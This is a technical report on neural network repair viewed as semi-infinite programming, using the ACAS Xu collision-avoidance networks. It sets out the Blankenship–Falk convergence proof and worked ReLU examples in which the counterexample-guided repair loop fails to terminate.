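# Exchange and cutting-plane methods from semi-infinite programming for repairing neural networks

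## Repair as a problem with infinitely many constraints

Neural network repair means changing the weights of a trained neural network so that it meets a requirement it violates, while keeping it as good as possible at its original task. The requirement usually covers a whole region of inputs, such as every encounter between an aircraft and a slow, distant intruder. Such a region contains infinitely many inputs, and each one imposes its own constraint on the network's finitely many weights. This makes repair a semi-infinite program, which is an optimisation problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints, and optimisation theory has theorems about how to solve such problems.

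Many repair tools search the region for an input on which the network fails, change the weights so that it no longer fails there, and repeat until the search finds no failure. The exchange algorithm from semi-infinite programming follows the same loop, and there are theorems on when it converges.

### ReLU networks and the ACAS Xu example

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W and adds a vector b. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, every hidden layer then replaces the negative entries of the result with 0, so it computes max(0, Wz + b) entry by entry. The last layer omits this step. The symbol θ stands for all the network's matrices and vectors, stacked into one list, and "weights" here means everything in that list.

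The usual test case for repair is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware could hold it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an array of 45 neural networks that can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies.

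Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and 13,305 weights in total. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score, so a high score marks a bad action.

Exact analysis of these networks is possible largely because they are very small. They have also remained in use as a benchmark. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes them as the most widely used reference implementation, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) had entrants check ten properties of them, four on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, for 186 cases in total.

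Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues object that no number of simulations can show that a network has no faults, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault may lie between the tested points.

### Properties, counterexamples and the safety score

A property consists of a set X of inputs and a requirement on the output that must hold for every x in X. A counterexample is an input in X for which the network's output violates the requirement.

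The property φ2 of Katz and colleagues concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. It requires that "clear of conflict" not be the least-advised action, so its score must not be the highest of the five. X contains the inputs where the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. The two angles are free. X is unbounded as defined because the distance has no upper limit, but each network has a bounded input domain, and restricting X to that domain gives a five-dimensional box.

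To treat the search for counterexamples as an optimisation problem, one needs a number that measures how well the network does at a given input. This is the safety score g(θ, x): at least 0 when the network with weights θ meets the requirement at x, and negative when it does not. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, give a recipe for building it. Write y₁ for the score of "clear of conflict" and y₂ to y₅ for the others. The requirement of φ2 is then a chain of alternatives:

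y₁ ≤ y₂ or y₁ ≤ y₃ or y₁ ≤ y₄ or y₁ ≤ y₅.

Each alternative holds exactly when a difference, such as y₂ − y₁, is at least 0. One true alternative is enough, and at least one of four numbers is non-negative exactly when their maximum is. So the "or" becomes a maximum:

$$g(\theta, x) = \max_{i \neq 1} y_i - y_1 .$$

Suppose the network gives "clear of conflict" a score of 20 and the other actions 5, 9, 12 and 18. The safety score is 18 − 20 = −2, and the input is a counterexample. If the 18 rises to 20, the safety score is 0 and the input passes, because a tie satisfies the formal version of φ2. The index 1 has to stay out of the maximum. With it in, the term y₁ − y₁ = 0 would keep the score from ever going negative and every network would count as safe. (The formula for φ2 in the appendix of the 2023 paper by Boetius, Leue and Sutter, a central source below, does include it, evidently by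 a slip.)

An "and" becomes a minimum, because several numbers are all non-negative exactly when their minimum is. A requirement that mixes "and" and "or" becomes a minimum of maxima. Three ACAS Xu properties about a distant, slow intruder show the difference. Katz and colleagues formulated φ1 and φ2, while the stricter φ12 comes from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018).

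| Property | Requirement on "clear of conflict" | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | its score is at most 1500 | 1500 − y₁ |
| φ2 | its score is not the highest | max of y₂, …, y₅, minus y₁ |
| φ12 | its score is the lowest | min of y₂, …, y₅, minus y₁ |

Only the sign of g has a fixed meaning. Another function with the same signs would have the same counterexamples but might rank them differently, so the worst counterexample, the one with the lowest safety score in all of X, depends on the choice of g.

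Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the networks violate φ2. They add that the violations come from a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. Repairing φ2 is therefore a good exercise for repair methods but provides little evidence about the safety of real aircraft.

Counterexamples to φ2 occupy whole regions of the input space, because the safety score of a ReLU network changes continuously with the input. A score of −2 at one point therefore means that the scores at all nearby points are also negative. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues plot the least-advised action of one network for different intruder positions, with the speeds and the heading held constant, and the violations fill a visible patch of the plane. A repair that corrected the network only at isolated points would leave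 the violations around them.

### The semi-infinite program

With the safety score in hand, the repair problem takes one line:

$$\text{minimise } J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta, x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in X .$$

The repair minimises the function J. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) names two choices of J from the literature, the training loss, which is the error measure that the original training minimised, and the distance between the new weights and the original ones. Distance needs no data, but it is a crude stand-in for performance, and Bauer-Marquart and colleagues warn that changing weights directly in this way may harm accuracy. The training loss measures performance directly but needs training data, which are not available for ACAS Xu. Boetius and colleagues therefore sampled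 inputs at random and used the original network's scores as the targets, so J still measures distance from the original network, but in its outputs instead of its weights.

The infinitely many constraints can also be combined into one. Let G(θ) be the worst score, the minimum of g(θ, x) over all x in X. The network is safe exactly when G(θ) ≥ 0. We have no formula for G, so checking whether even one candidate θ satisfies the constraints is a global optimisation problem over X. The NEOS Guide's *Semi Infinite Programming*, an online introduction to the field, lists this as one of the two main difficulties in solving semi-infinite problems numerically.

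*Semi-Infinite Programming* (López and Still, 2005) traces the field to Chebyshev approximation, which chooses a function's coefficients to minimize its largest error over an interval, and to Alfréd Haar's work on infinite systems of linear inequalities. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Kenneth Kortanek coined the term "semi-infinite programming" in 1962, and the first numerical methods followed in the early 1970s.

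This report writes the constraint as g ≥ 0, as do López and Still and the repair literature. A safe input therefore has a score of at least 0, and the worst input has the lowest score. Many classical texts write g ≤ 0 instead and look for the input that *maximises* the violation. The two versions differ only in the sign of g, which is flipped here when theorems from those texts are restated.

### The repair loop

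No solver can take in infinitely many constraints at once. The loop gets around this by keeping a finite list of them:

1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Choose weights θ that minimise J subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x on the list.
3. Search X for the input with the lowest safety score at these weights.
4. If that score is at least 0, stop: the network is safe.
5. Otherwise add the input to the list and go back to step 2.

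Step 2 is the master problem and step 3 is the inner problem. Each counterexample adds one constraint on the weights, called a cut, to the master problem.

Boetius and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand. The network has a single weight θ and computes θ − x. Its output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and the cost is J(θ) = |θ|. With no counterexamples yet, the master problem gives θ = 0. The inner problem then finds the lowest output, −1, at x = 1. This adds the cut θ − 1 ≥ 0, and the master problem now gives θ = 1, which raises the lowest output to 0. The loop stops after one counterexample because the cut at x = 1 implies the constraints at all the other inputs.

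In a real network, one cut rarely does so much. The worst input can lie anywhere in X, and when the weights change, it may move, or a distant input in X may become the worst instead. The five steps alone do not guarantee that the list stops growing.

The master problem and the inner problem are also hard in different ways. With the weights fixed, a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input. X divides into pieces according to which neurons output 0, and on each piece the network's output is a linear function plus a constant. Mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear problems with some yes-or-no variables, can therefore solve the inner problem for φ2 exactly, using one such variable per neuron. However, Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. Their solver took 82,419 seconds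 to find violations of φ2 in 35 networks, about 39 minutes per network.

The master problem fixes the inputs and varies the weights. Because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, the constraints are generally neither linear nor convex. Boetius and colleagues therefore require only a local minimiser in step 2, meaning weights that no small permissible change can improve.

Boetius and colleagues distinguish three kinds of search tool for step 3. An optimal verifier solves the inner problem exactly and returns a worst counterexample. An early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample it finds, however mild, or proves that none exists. The same program can often do both jobs. For their experiments, they modified ERAN, an existing verification tool, so that it either stops at the first violation or continues until it finds the lowest score. If the network is safe, even an early-exit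 verifier has to account for all of X, because there is no violation to stop at.

A falsifier is a fast search without any such guarantee. A typical one starts at several random inputs and follows the slope of the safety score downhill from each. If it finds no counterexample, the network can still be unsafe, because every descent may have ended in a local minimum while the violation lay elsewhere. A loop that uses a falsifier for speed therefore needs a verifier for the final check, as in SpecRepair by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues. The choice of tool determines whether some convergence proofs apply, but experiments are needed to show how much it matters in practice.

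### From robust optimisation to network weights

Boetius and colleagues describe their 2023 paper as the first to study the repair loop with these theoretical tools. They treat repair as robust optimisation, in which a constraint must hold for every value that an uncertain quantity may take. López and Still count robust optimisation among the applications of semi-infinite programming. Their example is an investor who divides a sum among several shares to maximise the gain under the worst returns considered possible. In repair, the weights correspond to the investor's division of the sum, and the inputs in X correspond to the returns.

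Using this approach, Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop stops after finitely many steps for some simple models, such as linear regression. They leave the question open for neural networks with a bounded input set, as in ACAS Xu.

The older theory relies on assumptions that were usually safe, but not all of them hold for neural networks. For most of their survey, López and Still assume that the index set (here X) is closed and bounded, and that g and its gradient with respect to the variables are continuous. The box of φ2 is closed and bounded. However, the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches between zero and a positive value, and the 13,305 weights can take any real values. *Recent Advances in Nonconvex Semi-infinite Programming* (2021) surveys about twenty years of algorithms that do not require convexity, so nonconvexity alone does not rule out using the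 theory. Which conditions of the classical theorems hold when the variables are a network's weights?

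## The exchange algorithm and why it converges

In 1976 Jerry Blankenship and James Falk published a convergence theorem for the loop that repair tools now use. The proof is short and uses each of the theorem's conditions at a specific step, so we can see how much of the conclusion no longer follows when a condition fails for neural networks.

The weights therefore come arbitrarily close to an optimal safe repair, but the loop may never reach safe weights, even when the network has only one adjustable weight.

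### The algorithm

The Blankenship–Falk algorithm is the repair loop with the weights restricted to a fixed, closed and bounded set Θ, such as all weights between −100 and 100. In each round k = 0, 1, 2, …, it solves both the master problem and the inner problem exactly.

In round k, the algorithm solves the master problem to get weights θₖ that minimize J over all weights in Θ that satisfy the cuts so far. It then solves the inner problem to find a worst input xₖ for θₖ. If g(θₖ, xₖ) ≥ 0, the algorithm stops and returns θₖ. Otherwise it adds the cut g(θ, xₖ) ≥ 0 and begins the next round. It also stops if no weights in Θ satisfy all the cuts, because then no repair exists in Θ.

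*Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) gives the algorithm in nearly this form. Its version accepts weights whose worst score is at least −ε, where ε is a tolerance. According to the paper, most methods for finding global solutions of nonconvex semi-infinite programs build on this algorithm.

### The proof

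Suppose that Θ and X are closed and bounded, that J and g are continuous, and that Θ contains at least one safe choice of weights. Let J* be the lowest cost of any safe weights in Θ. Then the algorithm either stops at safe weights of cost J*, or it runs forever with these results:

- The cost J(θₖ) never falls from one round to the next, and it tends to J*.
- The worst score G(θₖ) is negative in every round and tends to 0.
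- If some subsequence of the weights converges, its limit is safe and costs J*.

Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2019) prove in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* that the objective values converge even when the search for the worst input is somewhat inexact. The proof is simpler when the search is exact.

Each step of the algorithm can be carried out. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum, so a worst input xₖ exists. The weights in Θ that satisfy the cuts also form a closed and bounded set, so the master problem has a solution too. This set is never empty, because safe weights satisfy every possible cut.

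Now suppose that the algorithm never stops. The master problem keeps all its cuts, so the weights from every later round l satisfy the cut from round k:

$$g(\theta_l, x_k) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } l > k .$$

The weights θₖ violate this cut, because xₖ was a counterexample for them. So the score at xₖ is negative under θₖ and non-negative under all later weights. If some later weights lie very close to θₖ, the score at xₖ can differ only slightly between the two, so the violation in round k must have been small.

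Since Θ and X are closed and bounded, there is a subsequence of rounds along which the weights θₖ converge to some θ* in Θ and the worst inputs xₖ converge to some x* in X. From here on, k and l refer only to rounds in this subsequence.

If we hold k fixed in the inequality above and let l grow, the continuity of g gives g(θ*, xₖ) ≥ 0. If we then let k grow, continuity also gives g(θ*, x*) ≥ 0.

This makes the limit weights safe at one input. To cover the others, take any x in X. Since xₖ was a worst input for θₖ,

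$$g(\theta_k, x) \ge g(\theta_k, x_k) .$$

In the limit this becomes g(θ*, x) ≥ g(θ*, x*) ≥ 0. The input x was arbitrary, so θ* is safe.

θ* is also optimal. The master problem is a relaxation of the full problem: it has the same objective function but fewer constraints. All safe weights remain feasible for it, so J(θₖ) ≤ J* in every round, and by continuity J(θ*) ≤ J*. Since θ* is safe, J(θ*) ≥ J* as well, so J(θ*) = J*.

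The first two results in the list follow quickly. Each master problem has one more constraint than the last, so the objective value never decreases. If it tends to J* along a subsequence, it therefore does so along the whole sequence. The worst score g(θₖ, xₖ) is negative in every round and has the non-negative limit g(θ*, x*) along the subsequence, so that limit is 0. The same argument works inside any other subsequence, so the worst score tends to 0 over all rounds.

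| Condition | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Θ is closed and bounded | The master problem has a solution, and the weights have a convergent subsequence |
| X is closed and bounded | A worst input exists, and the worst inputs have a convergent subsequence |
| g is continuous in weights and input together | The limits keep the inequalities between safety scores |
| The master problem keeps every cut | Later weights satisfy all earlier cuts |
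| The search returns a worst input | Safety at x* extends to all of X |
| J is continuous | The master problem has a solution, and the cost of the limit is the limit of the costs |
| The master problem returns a global minimiser | The limit is a cheapest safe repair |

Without the boundedness conditions, the algorithm can fail to converge. *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables* analyzes this family of methods and describes such failures when the variables can grow without limit.

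Because the worst score tends to 0, a loop with any tolerance ε above 0 stops after finitely many rounds, at weights that violate the property by at most ε. If Θ contains no safe weights, the algorithm reaches a master problem with no solution after finitely many rounds. If every master problem had a solution, the loop would run forever, and the argument above would produce safe weights in Θ, which do not exist. The solver for the master problem must be able to recognise that the cuts have no common solution.

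### What the proof does without

Blankenship and Falk's general result requires only continuous functions on closed and bounded sets, so it applies to nonconvex problems too. They assume convexity only for a variant that may drop old cuts. Turan and colleagues relate the master problem to the cutting-plane methods of Cheney and Goldstein and of Kelley, which come from convex optimisation.

The proof also doesn't use gradients, so it isn't affected by the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, which violate a standing assumption in much of the semi-infinite literature.

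The master problem has to be solved globally only to guarantee that the limit minimises the objective. The safety argument works for any weights θₖ in Θ that satisfy the earlier cuts, whatever their objective value. A repair tool that cannot find a global minimiser therefore still guarantees that the limit is safe, though not that it is optimal. This matters for networks because their master problems are not convex and practical solvers return local minimisers.

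The theorem also does not guarantee that the whole sequence of weights converges. If J is the training loss, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes θ but leaves the network's output and J the same. There are then usually several optimal repairs, meaning repairs that minimize J, and the weights may keep jumping between the neighbourhoods of different ones even as the value of J converges. If there is only one optimal repair, every convergent subsequence has the same limit and the weights do converge to it.

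### What a stop guarantees

Much less theory is needed if the loop does stop. Boetius and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that the weights it returns in that case are a minimiser of the full repair problem, with all its infinitely many constraints.

The loop stops only when the worst score is at least 0, so the final weights are safe. They also minimise J among all weights that satisfy the cuts. Every safe choice of weights satisfies the cuts, so none can have a lower J.

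The result also holds for local minimisers. A local minimiser of the master problem has an objective value no higher than that of any nearby weights that satisfy the cuts, which include all nearby safe weights. So a tool that solves the master problem only locally still ends with a local minimiser of the full problem.

Neither step uses bounded sets or continuity, and an early-exit verifier is good enough for the final check.

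Every round before the last produces unsafe weights, since otherwise the loop would have stopped earlier. Interrupting the loop therefore leaves a network that still violates its property, along with a lower bound on the objective value of a repair. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) addresses this weakness with a modified method that takes a target objective value and either finds a point that meets the target and satisfies all the constraints, or proves that none exists. A binary search over targets then leads to a nearly optimal solution, and under mild assumptions the procedure ends after finitely many iterations.

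### A network on which the loop never stops

The following example is a derivation worked out here and does not come from the literature. The network has one input x between 0 and 2, one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons, and one output:

$$\mathrm{net}_b(x) = 2\max(0,\, b - x) + \max(0,\, x) - 1 .$$

The output must be at least 0 for every x in the interval, so the output itself is the safety score. For now, the repair may change only the bias b, which is 0 in the original network. The objective to minimize is |b|, the distance from that original value.

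When b is between 0 and 2, the output is 2b − x − 1 for x below b, which falls as x increases, and x − 1 for x above b, which rises. The worst input is therefore x = b, where the first neuron switches off and the output is b − 1. If b is negative, the lowest output is −1, and if b is greater than 2, the output is positive everywhere. So the network is safe exactly when b ≥ 1, and the smallest repair is to set b = 1.

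The loop starts at b = 0, where the worst input is x = 0 with a score of −1. In general, when the current bias bₖ is below 1, the worst input is x = bₖ, and it adds the cut

$$2\max(0,\, b - b_k) + b_k - 1 \ge 0 .$$

The first term has to make up the shortfall of 1 − bₖ, so b must exceed bₖ by at least half of that shortfall. The smallest such value is

$$b_{k+1} = b_k + \frac{1 - b_k}{2} = \frac{1 + b_k}{2} .$$

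This is also the answer to the next master problem, because the newest cut is stricter than all the earlier ones.

| Round | Bias b | Worst input | Worst score | New cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | b ≥ 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | b ≥ 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | b ≥ 7/8 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 7/8 | −1/8 | b ≥ 15/16 |

After k cuts the bias is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If Θ is the interval from −2 to 2, the example meets every condition of the convergence theorem. The costs and worst scores behave as the theorem predicts. Each worst input and each solution of the master problem is unique, so the run involves no unlucky choices.

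This happens because the worst input moves. Raising b by a small amount t raises the output at the old worst input by 2t. But the lowest point of the output moves right as b increases, and the score there improves by only t. So the loop fully corrects the old counterexample but closes only half of the remaining gap.

Choosing better counterexamples would not help. A cut at any input x below 1 requires b ≥ (1 + x)/2, which some values of b below 1 satisfy. A cut at an input of 1 or more holds for every b. The optimal bias for any finite list of inputs is therefore less than 1, so the network is still unsafe.

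In other problems, the choice of cut strongly affects how many rounds the algorithm needs. Turan and colleagues give an example from Alexander Mitsos with one variable between 0 and 6 and one index between 2 and 6. The minimum objective value is 8. The Blankenship–Falk algorithm starts with a lower bound of 4, reaches 4.19 in the second round and 5.62 in the tenth, and needs 28 rounds to reach 8. In each of the early rounds, the most violated constraint has an index just below the current value of the variable, and its cut lowers the variable by only about 0.2. A single cut at index 2 would have given the answer immediately. Turan and colleagues therefore propose selecting the cut that raises the lower bound the most instead of the one with the largest violation.

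The ReLU example converges quickly by comparison. The violation halves in every round and is below one millionth after 20 cuts. A user who accepts a small tolerance would hardly notice the problem, and requiring scores slightly above 0 in the master problem would make the loop stop.

### Repairing all the weights together

In 2023, Boetius and colleagues gave two reasons why they could not use their methods to determine whether the loop must terminate for networks with a bounded input set. Their termination proofs for simpler models rely on the worst inputs always lying at corners of X, which may not be true for a network. Their proof of non-termination uses counterexamples that grow without bound, which is impossible in a bounded input set.

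In the ReLU example, the counterexamples accumulate at x = 1 instead of diverging to infinity. But the example does not yet answer the question, because Boetius and colleagues define repair as changing all the weights jointly, and the loop above changed only one of the network's seven weights, counting biases. If the other six could change too, solving the master problem might give a combination of changes that makes the network safe after a few cuts.

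One way to prevent this is to make the other changes expensive. Let d be the sum of the absolute changes in the six other weights, and let the cost be

$$J(\theta) = |b| + M d$$

for some large number M. How large does M have to be? Suppose that changing the other weights by a total of d can alter the output at any input by at most L·d. Such a number L is a Lipschitz constant of the network in those weights.

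No such L exists over all possible weights, because the weights of the two layers multiply each other and the output can become arbitrarily sensitive. The cost function solves this problem by limiting how far the weights can move. Keeping the six other weights fixed and setting b = bₖ satisfies all the cuts up to round k at a cost below 1. Any solution with an equal or lower cost must therefore have |b| < 1 and d < 1/M. With M = 10, the other weights can change by less than 0.1 in total.

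In that small region the output is most sensitive to the weight that multiplies x in the first neuron. A change in this weight is multiplied by an input of at most 2 and an output weight of less than 2.1, so it changes the output by at most 4.2 times its size. The other five weights have smaller effects, so L = 4.2 is large enough.

Now compare what changing the other weights saves with what it costs. The change can lift the output at any input by at most s = L·d. The cuts on the list come from inputs where the network with the original six weights falls short by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A cut with a shortfall r greater than s still forces the bias to do the rest of the work. Its input is 1 − r, so it requires

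$$b \ge (1 - r) + \frac{r - s}{2} = 1 - \frac{r}{2} - \frac{s}{2} .$$

Let r be the smallest shortfall on the list that is greater than s. One always exists because s is at most 0.42 and the first shortfall is 1. If r belongs to the newest cut, then 1 − r/2 equals bₖ, and the bias can be at most s/2 below bₖ. If r belongs to an older cut, the next shortfall on the list is r/2, which is at most s. The bias must then be at least 1 − s − s/2, which is more than bₖ − 1.5s. In both cases, the other weights reduce |b| by at most 1.5s = 1.5·L·d and add M·d to the objective.

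If M is greater than 1.5L, which is 6.3 here, changing the other six weights always adds more to the objective than it removes. The solution to the master problem therefore keeps those weights fixed and sets b = bₖ. The network is then the same as before, so its worst input is the same, and the next round repeats the pattern. The bias takes the values 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, even though all seven weights are free to change.

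The factor M looks artificial, but rescaling the network removes it. Take

$$\mathrm{net}_b(x) = 20\max(0,\, b - x) + \max(0,\, 10x) - 1$$

for x between 0 and 0.2, and let the cost be the plain sum of the absolute changes in all seven weights. The bias now runs through 0, 0.05, 0.075 and so on towards 0.1. The total change in the other weights stays below 0.1, and each unit of it alters the output by at most 4.02. By the same argument as before, a unit of change in the other weights saves at most 0.15 × 4.02, or about 0.6, in the bias. It costs 1, so the master problem again leaves them alone.

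If this derivation is right, a bounded input set does not guarantee termination, so the answer to the 2023 question is no. The example is a standard ReLU network with a closed interval of inputs. Its objective is a distance from the original weights, one of the two kinds of objective that Boetius and colleagues name. They allow the master problem to return any local minimiser. Runs that pick other local minimisers might well stop, but a guarantee would have to cover this run too.

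The argument depends on how the objective measures distance. With the sum of absolute changes, even a tiny change in another weight adds to the objective in proportion to its size. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, a tiny change in another weight adds almost nothing once the bias has moved, so the master problem's solution would change the other weights slightly in every round, and the sequence would be different. The derivation does not show what happens in that case or when J is the training loss. It also gives no reason to expect endless runs on ACAS Xu. Boetius and colleagues observe that in practice the loop terminates even with early-exit verifiers, and they leave the explanation to future work.

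No published answer to their question seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that a verifier-driven loop yields a safe result if it terminates, but that termination is not guaranteed in general. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves termination, but for a different loop. Its proof relies on a finite set of constraints from which the procedure can remove members only finitely often. In the ReLU example, every round adds a new constraint from a continuum of possible ones, so this counting argument does not apply.

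### Weights with finite precision

The loop must stop if each weight can take only finitely many values, as on a computer, and the master problem searches exactly among them. The weights θₖ violate the cut from round k, and all later weights satisfy it, so the loop never tries the same weights twice. It must eventually find safe weights or run out of candidates. The argument works for any counterexample, mild or severe.

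This gives no useful bound on the running time, because an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights, and at 32 bits each there are 2 to the power of 425,760 combinations. In the one-bias example, though, rounding would end the loop early. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the 25th update rounds the bias to exactly 1, and the loop stops at a safe network. This works only because the last step rounds up. If it rounded down, the solver would return the previous bias again, even though that bias violates a cut.

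*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most a given number of weights can make a network meet its specification. It treats this as two separate computational problems, depending on whether the changed weights must lie on a finite grid or may be real numbers. The grid version belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class for questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, a quickly checkable condition holds?" The paper places the real-valued version in an analogous class for statements about the reals. Existing tools usually search over continuous weights and round afterwards, and the paper recommends that a tool should state which of the two problems it solves.

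## Bounded inputs, bounded weights and continuity

The convergence theorem assumes that inputs and weights each range over a closed and bounded set, and that the safety score is continuous in both. Most properties come with a bounded set of inputs. The assumption is harder to meet for the weights, because the repair problem itself doesn't limit their size.

### When the inputs have no bound

Boetius and colleagues show what can go wrong with a problem that has one weight θ and one input x, where x may be any real number (their Lemma A.1):

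$$\text{minimise } \max(0, -\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max(0,\, \theta - x) + \max(0, -\theta) - 1 \ge 0 \ \text{ for all real } x .$$

If θ is 0 or positive, the objective is 0 and the score is −1 at every input x ≥ θ, so no such θ is safe. If θ is negative, the first term of the score still vanishes for large x, so the second term must be at least 1. The safe weights are therefore θ ≤ −1, and the only solution is θ = −1, with an objective value of 1.

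The loop never finds it. Without cuts, every θ ≥ 0 solves the master problem, so suppose the solver returns θ = 0. Every x ≥ 0 is then a worst input. A cut at such an x requires either θ ≥ x + 1, which keeps the objective at 0, or θ ≤ −1, which raises it to at least 1, so the solver picks the first. The next worst input is at least as large as the new θ, the next θ exceeds that input by at least 1, and both grow without limit. Even with the smallest possible steps, θ takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the worst score stays at −1 and the objective at 0.

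If x is restricted to the interval from −B to B, a positive weight θ is safe once θ ≥ B + 1, because θ − x is then at least 1 for every permitted input. While θ is at most B, each round raises it by at least 1. If θ then falls between B and B + 1, one more cut at x = B makes it safe. With B = 100, a loop that starts at θ = 0 stops after at most 101 cuts, at a weight of 101 or more.

The bound on x makes the loop stop, but it also changes the answer. The weight θ = 101 violates the requirement at every input above 100, and a larger B moves the solution further from −1. An input bound should therefore describe the inputs that the network can receive. A bound on the weight works better in this example. If x stays unrestricted but θ must lie between −100 and 100, the cuts eventually rule out all the non-negative weights, and the master problem returns θ = −1.

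Proposition 4.2 of the same paper extends the lemma to a network with two weights that can both change. A run that keeps the first weight at −1 repeats the endless run above. A run that sets the first weight to 0 can stop, because the output then no longer depends on the input. The proposition therefore shows only that termination is not guaranteed. The network's architecture is unusual because it computes one output from the product of the two weights. Boetius and colleagues also give a fully connected example that behaves like the one in the lemma, but it allows the repair to change only one parameter.

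This failure usually does not occur with properties used in practice. For example, a robustness property covers all images in which each pixel differs from that of a given image by at most a fixed amount. These images form a closed box, as do the permitted inputs of φ2.

One exception is *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025), which uses a network to avoid solving an optimisation problem at every state of a controlled system. The network's possible inputs form an unbounded set, and the paper transforms them because the approximation theorem it relies on holds only on closed and bounded sets. For repair, a change of variables is not enough by itself. For example, u = x/(1 + |x|) maps the real line onto the open interval from −1 to 1, but the loop in Lemma A.1 would still produce the same sequence of weights.

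An input set that is bounded but not closed is easier to handle. If a property covers speeds below 60 and the score is non-negative for all of them, the score is also non-negative at 60 by continuity. We can therefore add the boundary without making the property stricter.

### Distance from the original weights

Let θ° be the original weights, let J(θ) be the distance ‖θ − θ°‖, and suppose that some safe weights θˢ exist. Since these satisfy every cut, a global master solution θₖ cannot cost more than they do:

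$$\|\theta_k - \theta^\circ\| \le \|\theta^s - \theta^\circ\| .$$

This also holds when θˢ is the nearest safe choice. Every master solution therefore lies in a closed ball around the original weights. The theorem applies with this ball as Θ, even if nobody has imposed a bound on the weights or knows the ball's radius.

For φ2, we can calculate a radius. If we replace the 50 incoming weights and the bias of the "clear of conflict" output with those of "weak left", the two scores tie at every input, which satisfies φ2. This is a poor repair because it erases what the network learned about "clear of conflict". But its distance D from the original weights is easy to compute, and no optimal repair is further away, so we can use D as the radius.

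If the solver finds only local minimisers, they could lie far outside the ball. Once D is known, adding the constraint ‖θ − θ°‖ ≤ D to the master problem keeps them inside and excludes no repair closer to θ° than the crude one.

If no safe weights exist, the argument gives no ball. The weights may then grow forever without the master problem ever becoming infeasible.

### Why a training loss gives no bound

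A training loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. For any c > 0,

$$\max(0,\, c z) = c \max(0,\, z) .$$

We can therefore multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c without changing the network's function. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this the neuron-wise rescaling symmetry. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 3, bias 1 and outgoing weight 2 contributes the same amount to the output if these values become 3000, 1000 and 0.002. The training loss is also the same, so a solver that minimises it may return the larger values. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) points out that optimisation can drift along these flat directions.

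Rescaling alone would be easy to handle. After each master problem, we could rescale every neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. This would not change the cuts or the loss, because both depend only on the function the network computes.

A harder problem arises because a network can meet a cut with a very narrow spike. The following example is worked out here. Take a network with one input between −1 and 1 and three hidden neurons, whose original output is −1 everywhere. The output must be at least 0, and J is the squared difference from the original output, integrated over the interval. Suppose that the first cut is at x = 0. The three neurons can add the function

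$$n \max(0,\, x + \tfrac1n) - 2n \max(0,\, x) + n \max(0,\, x - \tfrac1n) ,$$

which equals 1 at x = 0 and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/n on either side. The new output meets the cut at a cost of 2/(3n), or about 0.007 for n = 100. Larger values of n make the cost as small as we like. It can never be exactly 0, because a continuous output that reaches 0 at one point also differs from −1 nearby. So the master problem has no solution, and the weights grow without limit as the cost approaches 0. Meanwhile, any repair that is safe on the whole interval costs at least 2.

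If the loss instead uses a finite sample of inputs, as in the ACAS Xu experiments, a spike that fits between the sampled points adds nothing to the loss. A network has a limited number of neurons for forming spikes, so the example does not prove that such a loop runs forever. But it does show that very local corrections can give the lowest loss.

A related question in the literature on training is whether a best network of a given size exists. *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* (2023) proves that one does for networks with one hidden layer under suitable conditions, for example when the network approximates a continuous function. That result covers training without cuts. In the spike example, the original network is the best one before the first cut, but no best network exists afterwards.

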